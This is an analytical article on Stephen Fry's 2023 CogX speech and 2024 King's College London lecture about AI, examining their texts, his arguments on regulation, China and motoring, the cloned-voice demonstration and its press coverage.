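# Stephen Fry's 2023 CogX speech on AI and his 2024 lecture "AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?"

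## The two speeches: dates, settings and surviving texts

Stephen Fry, the English actor, writer and broadcaster, gave two speeches on artificial intelligence (AI) in London. He gave the first at the CogX Festival, a technology conference, in the O2 Arena on 14 September 2023 (the CogX speech). He gave the second at King's College London on 12 September 2024 (the King's lecture), and then published its text on his Substack newsletter as "AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?"

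CogX's page of festival highlights lists the first talk as "Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good". The billing on the day may have been broader. The transcript, *Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good* (2023), opens with "Utilizing technology as a force for good, as if", where Fry seems to be reading out his assigned title and declining to be bound by it. Traczyk's festival report for the International Business Times, *Is AI the future of sustainability?*, describes Fry's subject in nearly the same words.

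The second talk has three titles. King's College London advertised it as "AI: The means to an end or a means to the end?" The university's news report the next day, *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024), uses that title in a photo caption but "A means to an end" in the article itself. Fry published the lecture as "AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?", which makes the pun much darker. PRINT's *Meanwhile*, a column in a design magazine, quotes the lecture under the university's title, while TidBITS, a newsletter for Apple users, recommends it under Fry's.

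The CogX festival ran for three days, but Fry's court papers and a remark in his speech suggest that he spoke on 14 September 2023. As he left the stage, he fell about two metres onto concrete, breaking his leg, hip, pelvis and several ribs, and he is now suing the festival company and an events firm for up to £100,000. His court papers date the injuries to 14 September, as reported in STV News' *Sir Stephen Fry suing companies for up to £100,000 at High Court*. In the speech, Fry mentions a meeting in Washington that took place "yesterday", and that meeting was on the 13th. The case was still going in November 2026, when Ducrocq (2026) reported on it in *Stephen Fry Accused Of 'Not Looking Where He Was Going'*.

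The two audiences had little in common. Charlie Muirhead and Tabitha Goldstaub founded CogX in 2017 as an event about the impact of AI. By 2023 it had become a large business gathering, held at the O2 for the first time. In May, CogX (2023) advertised passes ranging from £45 for the exhibition to £4,995 for reserved seats and invitation-only dinners with speakers. It also forecast 90,000 visitors, a number still cited as the attendance, but afterwards reported "over 27,000". Other speakers included Queen Rania of Jordan and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection. The trade publication TechInformed reported that climate protesters also came because Shell was a main sponsor.

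The Digital Futures Institute at King's College London, which studies how people live with technology, hosted Fry's free 2024 lecture in the Great Hall on the Strand. He was the opening speaker of a series called "Living Well With Technology". According to *He's A National Treasure*, a report in the student newspaper Roar News, he held the audience's attention for over an hour. Marcus Weldon, the 13th president of the industrial laboratory Bell Labs, then joined him for a conversation.

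### What the texts are worth

The fullest text of the CogX speech is the transcript that the futurist Nikolas Badminton posted on his website, futurist.com, on 29 September 2023. It covers the whole talk and reads like unedited speech-recognition output. Most of the errors are easy to correct. For example, "Johto" is the painter Giotto, "gerbils" is Goebbels, "an utterly hopeless profit" is a prophet, and "John Kerry", in a passage about Cold War spies, is the novelist John le Carré. Other errors obscure the meaning. Early on, Fry jokes that "AI" in print looks like the name Al, and demands a lower-case i so that Al Pacino can stop reading that he threatens our way of life. The transcript loses the joke by rendering "Al" as "owl".

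The worst transcription error comes near the end, where the transcript has "users amongst us who are terrified of the possibility". Fry must have said "Zeuses". In the Greek myth he is using, the Titan Prometheus gives humans fire against the will of Zeus, king of the gods, and Fry compares the two to people who would and would not give machines self-awareness. Anyone who takes "users" as printed will think he was describing fear among the general public.

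TechInformed helps here because its reporter heard the same talk and describes the choice as one between Prometheus and Zeus. But its version is not always more accurate than the transcript. TechInformed quotes Fry as saying that AI models in general will advance faster than any technology "we have ever seen", while in the transcript he says this only of AI models "that can improve themselves". Transcription software that mishears names rarely adds a whole clause, so the transcript is probably right and the reporter probably shortened the quote. A video can settle such cases, and City, University of London's *Getting the next ten years right* (2024), an attendee's notes on the festival, points to recordings of the talks and features Fry's.

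The text of the King's lecture is much more reliable because Fry published it himself. The passage that PRINT reproduces follows his own rule about the lower-case i, with "Ai" throughout. A published script can still differ from what a speaker says on the night, but King's has put the full video online, so the two can be compared. News reports need a little more care because some of what reporters heard that evening may come from the conversation with Weldon, which would not be in the Substack text.

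### Fry before ChatGPT

Fry speaks about AI as a technology enthusiast. He once wrote a technology column for the Guardian called "Dork Talk". Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024) recalls his claims in the first instalment that he had owned the second Macintosh sold in Europe, after the novelist Douglas Adams bought the first, and had bought every smartphone he had come across. Fry (2017) told the audience at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, on 28 May 2017 that he was "no computer scientist, coder or programmer".

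That lecture is the best record of what Fry thought before chatbots became famous. The festival's director had asked him to propose a reform of the internet for the 500th anniversary of Luther's Reformation. Fry began by admitting that he had once believed the internet would dissolve borders, tribalism and ignorance, and had thought the Arab Spring proved him right when Twitter users helped to organise it. By 2017 he had a list of eleven worries, including fake news, the harvesting of personal data, the grooming of children, and a single catastrophic failure that would wipe out both bank accounts and title deeds.

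Fry then called most of these "small potatoes" compared with robotics, AI and internet-connected household objects, which he thought were merging into one technology. He expected this to make much of the human workforce obsolete, but thought it would lead to mass redeployment, not necessarily mass unemployment. His example was a Japanese insurer that had replaced 60 clerical workers with an AI system and one person to look after it. He also predicted that listeners would soon be humming tunes written by machines, and mentioned poems and novels in passing.

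Fry's hopes in the lecture are just as large. He looked forward to earlier diagnosis, faster drug development, bionic limbs and care robots for the elderly, and he repeated, without much scepticism, some scientists' claim that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive. For the arrival of artificial general intelligence (machines that think as broadly as people do), he cited a 2013 survey of experts whose median guess was 2040, and he didn't expect to have to worry about what came after that himself.

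His advice was "Prepare". He wanted people who worked on AI to teach it in schools, politicians to admit what they didn't understand, and the law to treat Facebook and Twitter as publishers, responsible for what they carry. He did not want to halt AI. "No technology has ever been stopped," he said. He compared preparing for it to motoring, where driving lessons, seat belts and traffic rules had made a dangerous machine tolerable.

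Much of Fry's Hay talk reappears in the CogX speech, including the motoring comparison, the myth of Pandora's jar, the line that technology is a verb and not a noun, and the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who skated to where the puck was going to be. At Hay, however, Fry said that technology is morally neutral and made no exception for AI, though he did mention building values into machines among possible careers for the audience's children. At CogX, he centred his argument on AI being an exception.

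His memory of the earlier lecture isn't fully reliable. In the CogX speech, Fry says he predicted at Hay "seven years ago" that every app and insurance company would soon claim to be using AI. The Hay lecture was six years earlier, and its published text doesn't contain the prediction. He may have made it in conversation at Hay, or at another event. In September 2017 he spoke on similar themes in a Bell Labs lecture, which survives on video as Nokia's *Stephen Fry "The future of humanity and technology"*, and discussed AI there with Marcus Weldon, who later joined him at King's.

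### September 2023

By the time Fry spoke at the O2, AI had become a subject of ordinary conversation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year earlier, in late 2022. Minton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dates the chatbot hype from then.

Fry gave the CogX speech during a strike by the American screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, of which he is a member. He told the audience that its members had been on strike for "close on three months", but it had been exactly two. More than 60,000 actors had walked out on 14 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Fry may have been thinking of the screenwriters, who had gone on strike more than two months before the actors. The use of AI was one of the issues, along with streaming payments, and the actors' strike lasted 118 days, according to Fortune (2023). When Fry played the audience an AI copy of his own voice, he was demonstrating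 a use of AI that his union was disputing at the time.

The other piece of news was the Washington meeting on 13 September. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that more than 60 US senators met behind closed doors with some 20 technology and civil society leaders, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fry overstated the outcome when he told his audience that the executives had announced an "overwhelming consensus" on regulation. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the executives "loosely endorsed" the idea of regulation, with little agreement on what the rules should be.

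### Terms that both speeches take for granted

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. CWI's *There's No I in AI* (2026), a talk from the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes a toy version that anyone could run by hand. You list which letters can follow each letter in an English text (after q, only u). Then you pick a letter at random, pick one of its possible followers, then a follower of that, and so on. The result is gibberish, but with groups of three letters instead of two it starts to look like English, with strings such as "his off be ain". A large language model works with pieces of words, uses far more of the preceding text, and replaces the table of followers with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers.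 It still produces its answer one piece at a time. Whether this added complexity amounts to understanding is a separate question, on which Fry takes a side at CogX.

Training data is the material an AI system learns from, such as text for a chatbot, pictures for an image generator or recordings for an artificial voice. In the CogX speech, Fry says that early AI research stalled partly because there was not yet enough digital data. In the King's lecture, he compares the data people have since left online to crude oil. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person.

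Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Fry puts the period at about 18 months; Moore himself settled on two years. To show the effect, Fry takes ASCI Red, the most powerful computer of 1996, which cost $75 million in today's money and could do a trillion calculations a second, and says that a PlayStation 3 could match it ten years later. (He also puts the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by IBM's Deep Blue in that year. Kasparov lost a game in 1996 but won the match, and the defeat came in 1997, the date in Gresham College's *AI Will Be Your Overlord*.)

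The price drop in Fry's example is larger than Moore's law predicts. Doubling every 18 months for ten years gives a gain of about 100 times, which would cut $75 million to $750,000, but the console cost about $600. Part of the gap arises because the supercomputer's speed was measured on high-precision arithmetic, while the console's was a theoretical peak, mostly from its graphics chip. Mass production explains some of the rest. But Fry says he prefers to think of Moore's law as a fall in cost, and for that he needs only the weaker claim that computing keeps getting cheaper, which it did. At CogX he applied it to convincing deepfake video, which he said already existed and would soon cost almost nothing.

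## The CogX speech: why AI is dangerous and hard to regulate

In the CogX speech, Fry (2023) drew on his own mistake about the internet to discuss AI. He had gone online in the late 1980s, before the web existed, and came to imagine the internet as a free city of museums, libraries and meeting places with only "a few dark alleys". He then retold the myth of Pandora. The gods gave her a jar and told her never to open it. When she did, misery, crime, war and falsehood flew out, and she slammed the lid shut, trapping hope inside. By 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, Fry thought the internet's jar was plainly open. He asked whether anyone could be foolish enough to expect better from AI.

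This argument is weak. One bad forecast about the internet is little evidence about a different technology, and Fry had just called himself a hopeless prophet, which should count against his gloomy predictions as much as his cheerful ones. The story is more useful as an example of timing. The internet's benefits were visible in its first years, but many of its harms needed a mass of users before anyone could profit from them. Fry had also become less hopeful since his Hay lecture, where he wanted to keep the lid off so that hope could fly out too (Fry, 2017). In the CogX speech, hope was still trapped inside.

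### Parrots and motor cars

Fry first answered his own question by saying that the chatbots of 2023 were not AI "in any meaningful sense of intelligence". He borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots" from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who had used it to describe them as programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. He granted that they might pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. He also thought they would save work for students and paralegals. He showed the audience portraits of himself that the image generator Midjourney had made in the style of Degas, and played them an AI copy of his voice.

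Fry then warned his audience not to judge AI by its present form. Karl Benz's first car was clumsy and smelly, and its driver had to be ready to climb out and adjust the engine every mile or so. Nobody who saw it imagined motorways, motels or ten-storey car parks. Fry called technology a verb, not a noun, because any description of a device is out of date by the time people have acted on it. He expected "AI models that can improve themselves" to advance faster than any technology before them.

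Fry gave only one sentence of his 2023 speech to the possibility of AI models building their successors, but it was probably the best forecast in the speech. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal speed limits on models that build their successors.

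His verdict on chatbots has aged much worse. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported on 20 November that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized form of Bernhard Riemann's conjecture. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the original, which concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson's title was meant to mock Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots", but he had to add an update because readers thought he was insulting the models.

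"Stochastic parrot" is a claim about what kind of thing a language model is, and it suggests a limit on what such a model can do. That limit would apply to later models too, although Fry could reply that he was speaking only of the chatbots of 2023 and had said better systems would come. A model that only repeated what it had read could not produce a proof that nobody had written. Such a proof doesn't settle whether the models are aware of anything.

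### The dilemma over values and China

The middle of the speech holds its most ambitious argument. A printing press has no "moral valency", Fry's phrase for a built-in moral direction. It will print Shakespeare's sonnets on Monday and *Mein Kampf* on Tuesday, and a gun doesn't know its target. AI systems, he said, are the exception, because "we insist that they must" have one. From there Fry reasoned roughly as follows:

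1. People must give AI systems values. A system that learns from the whole internet without guidance may absorb the prejudices it finds there.
2. People do not agree on which values to give.
3. China will build in its own, placing the Communist Party above the individual, and its systems will spread through the internet that everyone uses.
4. Western countries will limit their own AI's power to watch and report on citizens, and so will choose less powerful "weapons" than their rivals.
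5. To draw level, they would have to adopt the rival's morals and give up the values they were defending.

He concluded that, whichever course the West takes, AI "will constrict our freedom, security and our privacy".

Fry's case for giving AI values is sound as far as it goes. A model trained on human writing does pick up the attitudes in that writing, and a developer who leaves them alone has made a choice too. He was shakier on how to do it. He imagined "primary directives" that the system cannot break, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Developers can't install a rule of that kind in a language model. They train it towards the behaviour they want, which makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. (Asimov, for his part, got many of his plots from robots whose laws misfired.)

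After raising the problem of disagreement, Fry proposed to "drive over that", though he did contrast the present with the "broad enlightenment consensus" behind the US Constitution. Its framers fought bitterly over slavery and other issues, and much of what they agreed on was a procedure for settling later arguments. A similar procedure might work for AI. One would be needed because even the values Fry listed conflict. He wanted AI to respect free speech and also to give children special protection, and anyone drafting an online safety law has to trade one against the other.

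Fry said "there can be no question" that China was building exactly such systems, and his only example of their reach was TikTok. He was largely right about the systems' values. China's interim rules on generative AI, which came into force on 15 August 2023, a month before he spoke, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion of the state. But the rules apply to services offered to the public inside mainland China, so they don't support his further claim that Chinese AI would "contaminate every corner" of everyone else's digital world. He also gave no grounds for thinking that Chinese systems matched or surpassed Western ones.

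The weakest step is the fourth, where Fry assumes that a freer AI is a weaker one. A government that forbids its police to use AI to read everyone's messages can still have the best systems for designing drugs, writing software or defending its networks. The power to spy on your own citizens is of little use against another country. China's systems are restricted too, since by Fry's account they must never question the party.

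The claim is harder to dismiss in its broader form, which covers far more than surveillance. TechInformed summarised Fry as saying that the West might limit AI according to its morals while Russia and China might not. Any safeguard that takes time, such as testing a model before release, could make a country lose its lead if its rivals skip it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

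But Amodei also suggests an option that Fry didn't list, which is to make a deal with the rival. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Fry's own comparison should have led him to this option. He likened the dilemma to the Cold War of John le Carré's novels, in which Western spies become as ruthless as their enemies. But the Cold War also produced a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and, from the 1970s, treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and neither side had to adopt the other's morals to agree to them.

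So Fry has shown that a government faces real pressure to drop its scruples when a rival has fewer, but not that the West must lose its freedom whatever it does.

### Cars, aircraft and the BBC

Fry then turned to technologies that people had already learned to live with. "Almost from the very beginning, we controlled how people were allowed to drive", he said, listing driving tests, age limits, insurance, drink-driving laws, speed limits, tyre standards and seat belts.

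His slips over Kasparov, the actors' strike and the PlayStation leave his argument where it was. This one matters because the argument rests on it, and for most of the rules he named it is wrong. The British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* puts the first recorded sale of a manufactured car, a Benz, in 1888. (The transcript dates Benz's first working car to 1895, perhaps a mishearing of 1885.) Licences came in 1903, but only to identify drivers, who bought them over the counter at the post office for five shillings. Other rules took much longer:

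| Rule in Britain | Date | Years after the first recorded sale |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory driving test for new drivers | 1 June 1935 | 47 |
| Legal alcohol limit for drivers | 8 October 1967 | 79 |
| Compulsory wearing of seat belts | 31 January 1983 | 95 |

Speed limits fit his claim better, since Britain had them before it had cars. An act of 1865 limited steam engines on the road to four miles an hour. Parliament spent decades loosening the limits and abolished them for cars in 1930, then set a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns in 1935. By then more than 7,000 people a year were dying on roads with about 2.4 million vehicles. In 2008, with 26.5 million vehicles, 2,538 people died, so deaths per vehicle had fallen by about 97%. Better cars and better medicine explain some of the drop, but the record supports Fry's view that rules can make a dangerous machine tolerable, though it doesn't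 support the idea that they arrive in time.

The seat-belt law passed only after 11 failed attempts, according to the consumer organisation Which? (2018), which had campaigned for it since 1962. At the Washington meeting that Fry cited, Musk said carmakers had opposed seat belts "for a very long time", although the data showed that they saved lives (Roll Call, 2023). At Hay, Fry said only that "we developed" such rules, which is true, and did not claim that it happened quickly.

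Fry mentions aviation in only one sentence of the speech, but it would have been a better example for his argument. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and by 1919 governments had drawn up a convention in Paris that covered pilots' certificates and the airworthiness of planes. The rules had to be international because planes cross borders.

Fry spent longer on broadcasting, where regulators demand fairness and decency although nobody agrees what those are. He said language and nudity that would have shocked viewers in the 1970s are now acceptable, while some of that era's portrayals of women and ethnic minorities no longer are. Left and right each think the BBC favours the other side. Yet the system more or less works, and Fry wondered about an AI counterpart to Ofcom and Ofsted, the bodies that oversee British broadcasting and English schools.

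This answers his own worry about values fairly well, since it shows that regulation can survive permanent disagreement. It is less helpful as a model for regulating AI. A regulator can watch a broadcast and rule on a complaint because everyone receives the same programme, but a chatbot writes a different answer for each user, and usually only that user sees it.

### Why would the companies ask for rules?

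Fry took some comfort in the news from Washington. He called Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg "dyed in the wool Randian libertarians", after Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed unregulated capitalism. If people like that favoured government control, he said, "that must mean something". His argument works only if regulation would harm the people asking for it, because a statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests.

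Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said that everyone at the meeting raised a hand when he asked whether the government should regulate AI, The Hill reported, but the participants could not agree even on which agency should do it. Two senators from opposite parties, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, objected to the role the closed meeting gave technology billionaires, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023).

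Their worry suggests a less flattering explanation, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its interests. A large company may welcome an expensive safety requirement because it can afford to comply and a start-up can't.

Three years later, the same argument continues over a much more detailed plan. Amodei's outline for a law on the most advanced models includes mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the outline also suggests a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next, and government power to block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the costs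 because they are fixed, but that the many small custom models used by businesses could not survive them.

That objection is reasonable against rules covering every model but much weaker against rules for only the most advanced ones, which are the subject of Amodei's outline. VandeHei and Allen note, however, that safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models.

Other critics want regulation but distrust the AI companies proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

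A company can also want regulation for a competitive reason that is neither noble nor devious. Senator Todd Young said after the 2023 meeting that, without regulation, the incentives favour whoever gets models to consumers quickly, as Roll Call reported. A firm that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a law that slows everyone hurts it much less. Amodei makes this argument for legislation, and Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. It recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is not a great sacrifice but is better evidence of sincerity than raising a hand in support of regulation.

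Fry could reasonably infer that the executives saw some advantage in regulation, but he couldn't tell from their support alone whether the public would benefit too. That depends on what the rules require, which models they cover and who appoints the inspectors, and nobody had settled any of this in September 2023.

### Borders and trust

Even if the executives were sincere, Fry saw two obstacles to regulation. The first was that American or British rules "won't work abroad", which is still the main difficulty. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which developers would report incidents and let independent experts check their work. But hours before Burnham called for global standards at the United Nations, Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according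 to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Governments have managed to write international rules for aviation, but they had a strong reason to, because an airline that ignored the rules could not land abroad, whereas an AI model can be used abroad without physically entering the country.

The second obstacle Fry described was a lack of trust. He said motoring and the BBC grew up in a hierarchical Britain, where people usually obeyed their rulers even when they didn't respect them. He was glad to see that world go, but said that now "we trust no one", except possibly the naturalist David Attenborough.

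The seat-belt law fits this theory poorly. It took effect in 1983, long after the age of deference that Fry describes, and according to Which?, the share of people in front seats observed wearing a belt soon rose from 40% to 90%. Drivers needed a clear rule, a fine and a benefit they could understand, but they didn't need to revere the government. Distrust may do more harm earlier, when somebody has to be chosen to write the rule and every candidate looks compromised, as in the quarrel over Amodei's plan.

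### The wave and the fire

Fry opened the speech by asking his listeners to remember a family building sandcastles on a beach with their backs to the sea. Near the end he explained that the family was the human race. The currents gathering out at sea were quantum computing, robotics, gene editing, brain-computer links and new materials. He said each could transform human life by itself, and that with AI amplifying them all, they would join into a tsunami. Politicians, he said, were meanwhile writing budgets and manifestos for a world that would soon cease to exist.

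Fry's tsunami image is vivid, but he asserted the convergence without showing it. His list mixes technologies at very different stages of development. For example, engineers had been using gallium arsenide, one of his "revolutionary new materials", for decades. The image also fits poorly with his passage on motoring, because a tsunami can't be controlled with rules like licensing and seat belts, and the family can only turn round and run. Fry then softened the image, hoping that medical advances and better ways to teach children would outweigh the surveillance and unemployment, and suggesting that AI might offer the best remedy for its own dangers.

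Fry closed with the myth of Prometheus. In his telling, the stolen fire was both the heat that lets people work metal and the self-awareness that had set the gods apart. Zeus feared that humans who had it would one day unseat the gods, and Fry said they did so in the Enlightenment. When Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus", humans could still see themselves as the rebels. In Fry's account, they are now in the gods' position, wondering whether to give the fire to AI systems, the "clever little parrots". He said there was no right answer. He returned to the myth in Jaipur, India, in January 2026.

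TechInformed's reporter asked whether the choice had to be so stark and whether Prometheus could have worked with Zeus. The reporter preferred another festival speaker, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who wanted to develop AI under international regulation.

A bigger problem with the myth is that it makes self-awareness the thing to fear. Fry defined the "singularity" as the moment when AI reaches human-like self-consciousness. At Hay he had used an older definition, from the mathematician John von Neumann, of a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. That definition fits the present argument better because it doesn't mention consciousness, and the rules under discussion would apply to the models that worry Burnham and Amodei whether or not they are aware of anything.

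## The copied voice played at CogX and the press coverage it drew

Most of the reporting on the CogX speech concentrated on a demonstration that fills about a tenth of the transcript, and ignored what Fry said about China, motor cars and Prometheus. Fry (2023) told the audience that AI was a burning issue in the actors' strike and offered to show why with two recordings. He said the first would be him reading the commentary for a film about the Dutch resistance, and the second an AI version. He played a clip, said "Now let's hear the AI version", and then revealed that the clip they had just heard was the AI version. "I said not one word of that," he told them. According to St Martin-in-the-Fields' *The Conversation*, the listing for a later talk at the London church, the fake had fooled his mother.

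The clip is about Lau Mazirel, a Dutch lawyer. At the Paris world's fair of 1937 she heard German scientists explain how they meant to purify their race. She went to Germany to see the camps, then warned the Dutch government that its population records, which listed everyone's religion, would be a disaster for Jews if the Nazis got hold of them. The government ignored her. The narration then moves to the occupation and names Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands for Hitler, and the SS captain Ferdinand aus der Fünten.

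If the transcript is right, the clip also misdates the German invasion to 14 May 1940. It began on 10 May, and listeners who noticed the error would have attributed it to Fry.

### Why the German and Dutch names mattered

Fry said that the machine had learned only from his audiobooks of J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels, and he pointed out that the names in the clip, and words such as "Hauptsturmführer", don't appear in those novels. The old way to fake a speech, cutting words out of recordings and joining them together, can't produce a word that the speaker never recorded. Fry called the results of that method "mashups" and said they were completely obvious.

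The new names and the natural phrasing together are good evidence of a trained model. The names alone don't quite prove Fry's point, because speech synthesisers of the 1990s could assemble almost any word from recorded fragments shorter than a syllable, though listeners could usually hear the joins. His observation that the voice modulated its words to fit the meaning of each sentence therefore matters at least as much.

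They don't show that the machine worked alone. Some cloning tools start from another person's speech instead of a written script, and change the voice while keeping the speaker's timing and pronunciation. A narrator who knew Dutch and German could have read the Mazirel script, and the software could have made the reading sound like Fry. Fry would still have said none of it, but the unknown narrator would deserve some of the credit for the phrasing.

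### How to clone a voice

Methods vary, but a typical system that works from text goes through these steps:

1. The developer cuts the recordings into clips a few seconds long and matches each one to its text.
2. Software converts each clip into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment.
3. A neural network that has already practised on thousands of other speakers learns to predict these charts from the text. The developer adjusts it until its predictions match the target's voice.
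4. Given a new sentence, the network predicts a chart for it, and a second network turns the chart into sound.

The model learns how a speaker forms each sound and how their pitch and pace change over a sentence, rather than storing whole words, so it can pronounce a name that wasn't in its training recordings. English has no vowel like the "ü" in Fünten, but a network trained on German speakers can produce it.

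Audiobooks suit this process very well because one person reads for hours in a quiet studio and the exact text is already in print. Fry told the audience that the machine had needed "just seven audio books", but he has narrated more than 100 hours of the Harry Potter series, according to Toba News' *'Harry Potter' narrator Stephen Fry says AI was used*. In 2025 ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, told customers that a minute or two of clear speech was enough for a quick copy and that about three hours was ideal for its best one. Whoever cloned Fry's voice had over 30 times that ideal amount.

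The smallest figure cited for the amount of audio needed to clone a voice is three seconds, from a British campaign group quoted in The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The figure is plausible. In January 2023, eight months before Fry spoke, Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Such a short sample can capture the sound of a voice but very little of how its owner reads a story. It may still be enough for a fraudulent phone call, which puts many people besides performers at risk.

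### Who made the clip?

None of the reports in Fortune, Business Insider, the Independent, Futurism or TechInformed names the maker of the clone or the film. Fry said that someone had trained the system on his Harry Potter readings without his knowledge or permission. He seems to have learned of it about six months earlier, though the sentence in the transcript is garbled. His agents in Britain and America "went ballistic". He didn't say how he knew which recordings the maker had used. Dupré was unusually careful in *Actor Stephen Fry Furious After AI Rips Off His Voice Without Permission*, writing only that the AI had "likely" learned from the audiobooks.

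It is uncertain whether there was a film. Fry mentioned one while he was still pretending that the voice was his own, but after the reveal he said only that the machine had made "that new narration". TechInformed reported that someone had used the clone in a documentary, and the Guardian made the same claim in its headline. They may be right, but the transcript shows only that there was a narration in the style of a documentary.

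The origin of the clip is unknown. It may be connected with Channel 4's *Stephen Fry: Willem and Frieda – Defying the Nazis*, broadcast on 2 March 2023, in which Fry told the story of Willem Arondeus, who led a raid on the Amsterdam records office to destroy the Nazis' duplicate identity cards. Mazirel helped to plan that raid, and the programme aired about six months before the CogX speech, when Fry seems to have learned of the clone. But no source links the clip to the programme, and its producers had little reason to fake a presenter they had already hired.

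### What the newspapers kept

Taylor's *Actor Stephen Fry says his voice was stolen* (2023) reported the demonstration in Fortune on 15 September, the day after the speech. Many of the later stories were second-hand. Business Insider's *'Harry Potter' audiobook narrator Stephen Fry said AI was used* (2023), published on 18 September, cites Fortune and the trade site Deadline. Dupré's piece for Futurism on the 19th relied on Deadline, and Murray's *Stephen Fry says his agents 'went ballistic' over AI impersonation* (2023), published in the Independent on the 20th, relied on Fortune. The Guardian published "Stephen Fry denounces use of AI version of his voice in documentary" the same day.

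The story lost some accuracy as it spread. Business Insider reported that the audio came from a "mashup", although Fry had said it wasn't one. It also wrote that someone had used the technology "illegally", whereas Fry had complained of a lack of permission, which doesn't always make the use illegal. Taylor's article ends its account of the speech with a quotation that joins a remark about the speed of AI, from the middle of the talk, to the last line, about what a weird time it is to be alive. Murray and TechInformed print the same joined quotation.

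The word "illegally" also appears in the heading of an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Stephen Fry's Voice Illegally Cloned by AI Using Harry Potter Audiobooks*, gathers 46 articles from 16 to 22 September, 21 of them with Spanish headlines. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry shows how far the story travelled, but the articles repeat Fry's account and don't independently confirm it. The database also classifies the articles inconsistently. It counts nearly all of them as reports of an "incident", meaning harm that has already happened, but files the New York Post's version of the same story as a "hazard", meaning harm that might happen.

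None of the 46 headlines mentions regulation. The full articles by Taylor, Dupré, Murray and Business Insider don't report Fry's case for it either, although he had brought up the clone as a lead-in to asking what rules AI needed. The exception was TechInformed, which covered the voice in a few sentences and then moved on to regulation, the arms race with China and Russia, and the choice between Prometheus and Zeus.

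Editors understandably focused on the cloned voice, because a famous actor had lost control of his voice during an actors' strike and the story involved Harry Potter. As a result, most readers heard about the harm but not about regulation, the remedy Fry was discussing. By 21 September the Mirror had combined the clone with his fall from the stage, making regulation even less likely to get attention.

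### The price of a fake face

The coverage also altered what Fry had forecast about video. In Taylor's version, he warned that deepfake video would soon be as convincing as the audio. In the transcript, he starts to say this but corrects himself ("it already is") and predicts only that the cost will fall.

He was right on both counts. Convincing deepfakes of Tom Cruise had spread online in 2021, but they took a visual effects artist, an actor who could impersonate Cruise, and a good deal of work on each clip. In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app that turned a typed description into a short video with matching speech. It was free to users at first, with OpenAI paying for the computing, and developers who built on the same model paid ten cents or more per second of video. The price to users determines how many people can make a fake, and it had fallen to almost nothing within about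 two years of the speech. Within weeks of the release, the actor Bryan Cranston complained that people had used Sora to copy his face and voice without his consent, and OpenAI tightened its controls.

### What performers have won since

The strike ended in November 2023 with a contract that had its first detailed rules on AI. A studio that wants to make a digital replica of an actor it employs must describe the intended use, get the actor's consent, and generally pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If it builds a replica from existing material without hiring the actor, the case closest to Fry's, it must still get consent and negotiate a fee. Exceptions cover uses such as satire and historical or biographical works. A larger gap is that a union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it gives an actor no claim against a stranger who clones their voice from audiobooks.

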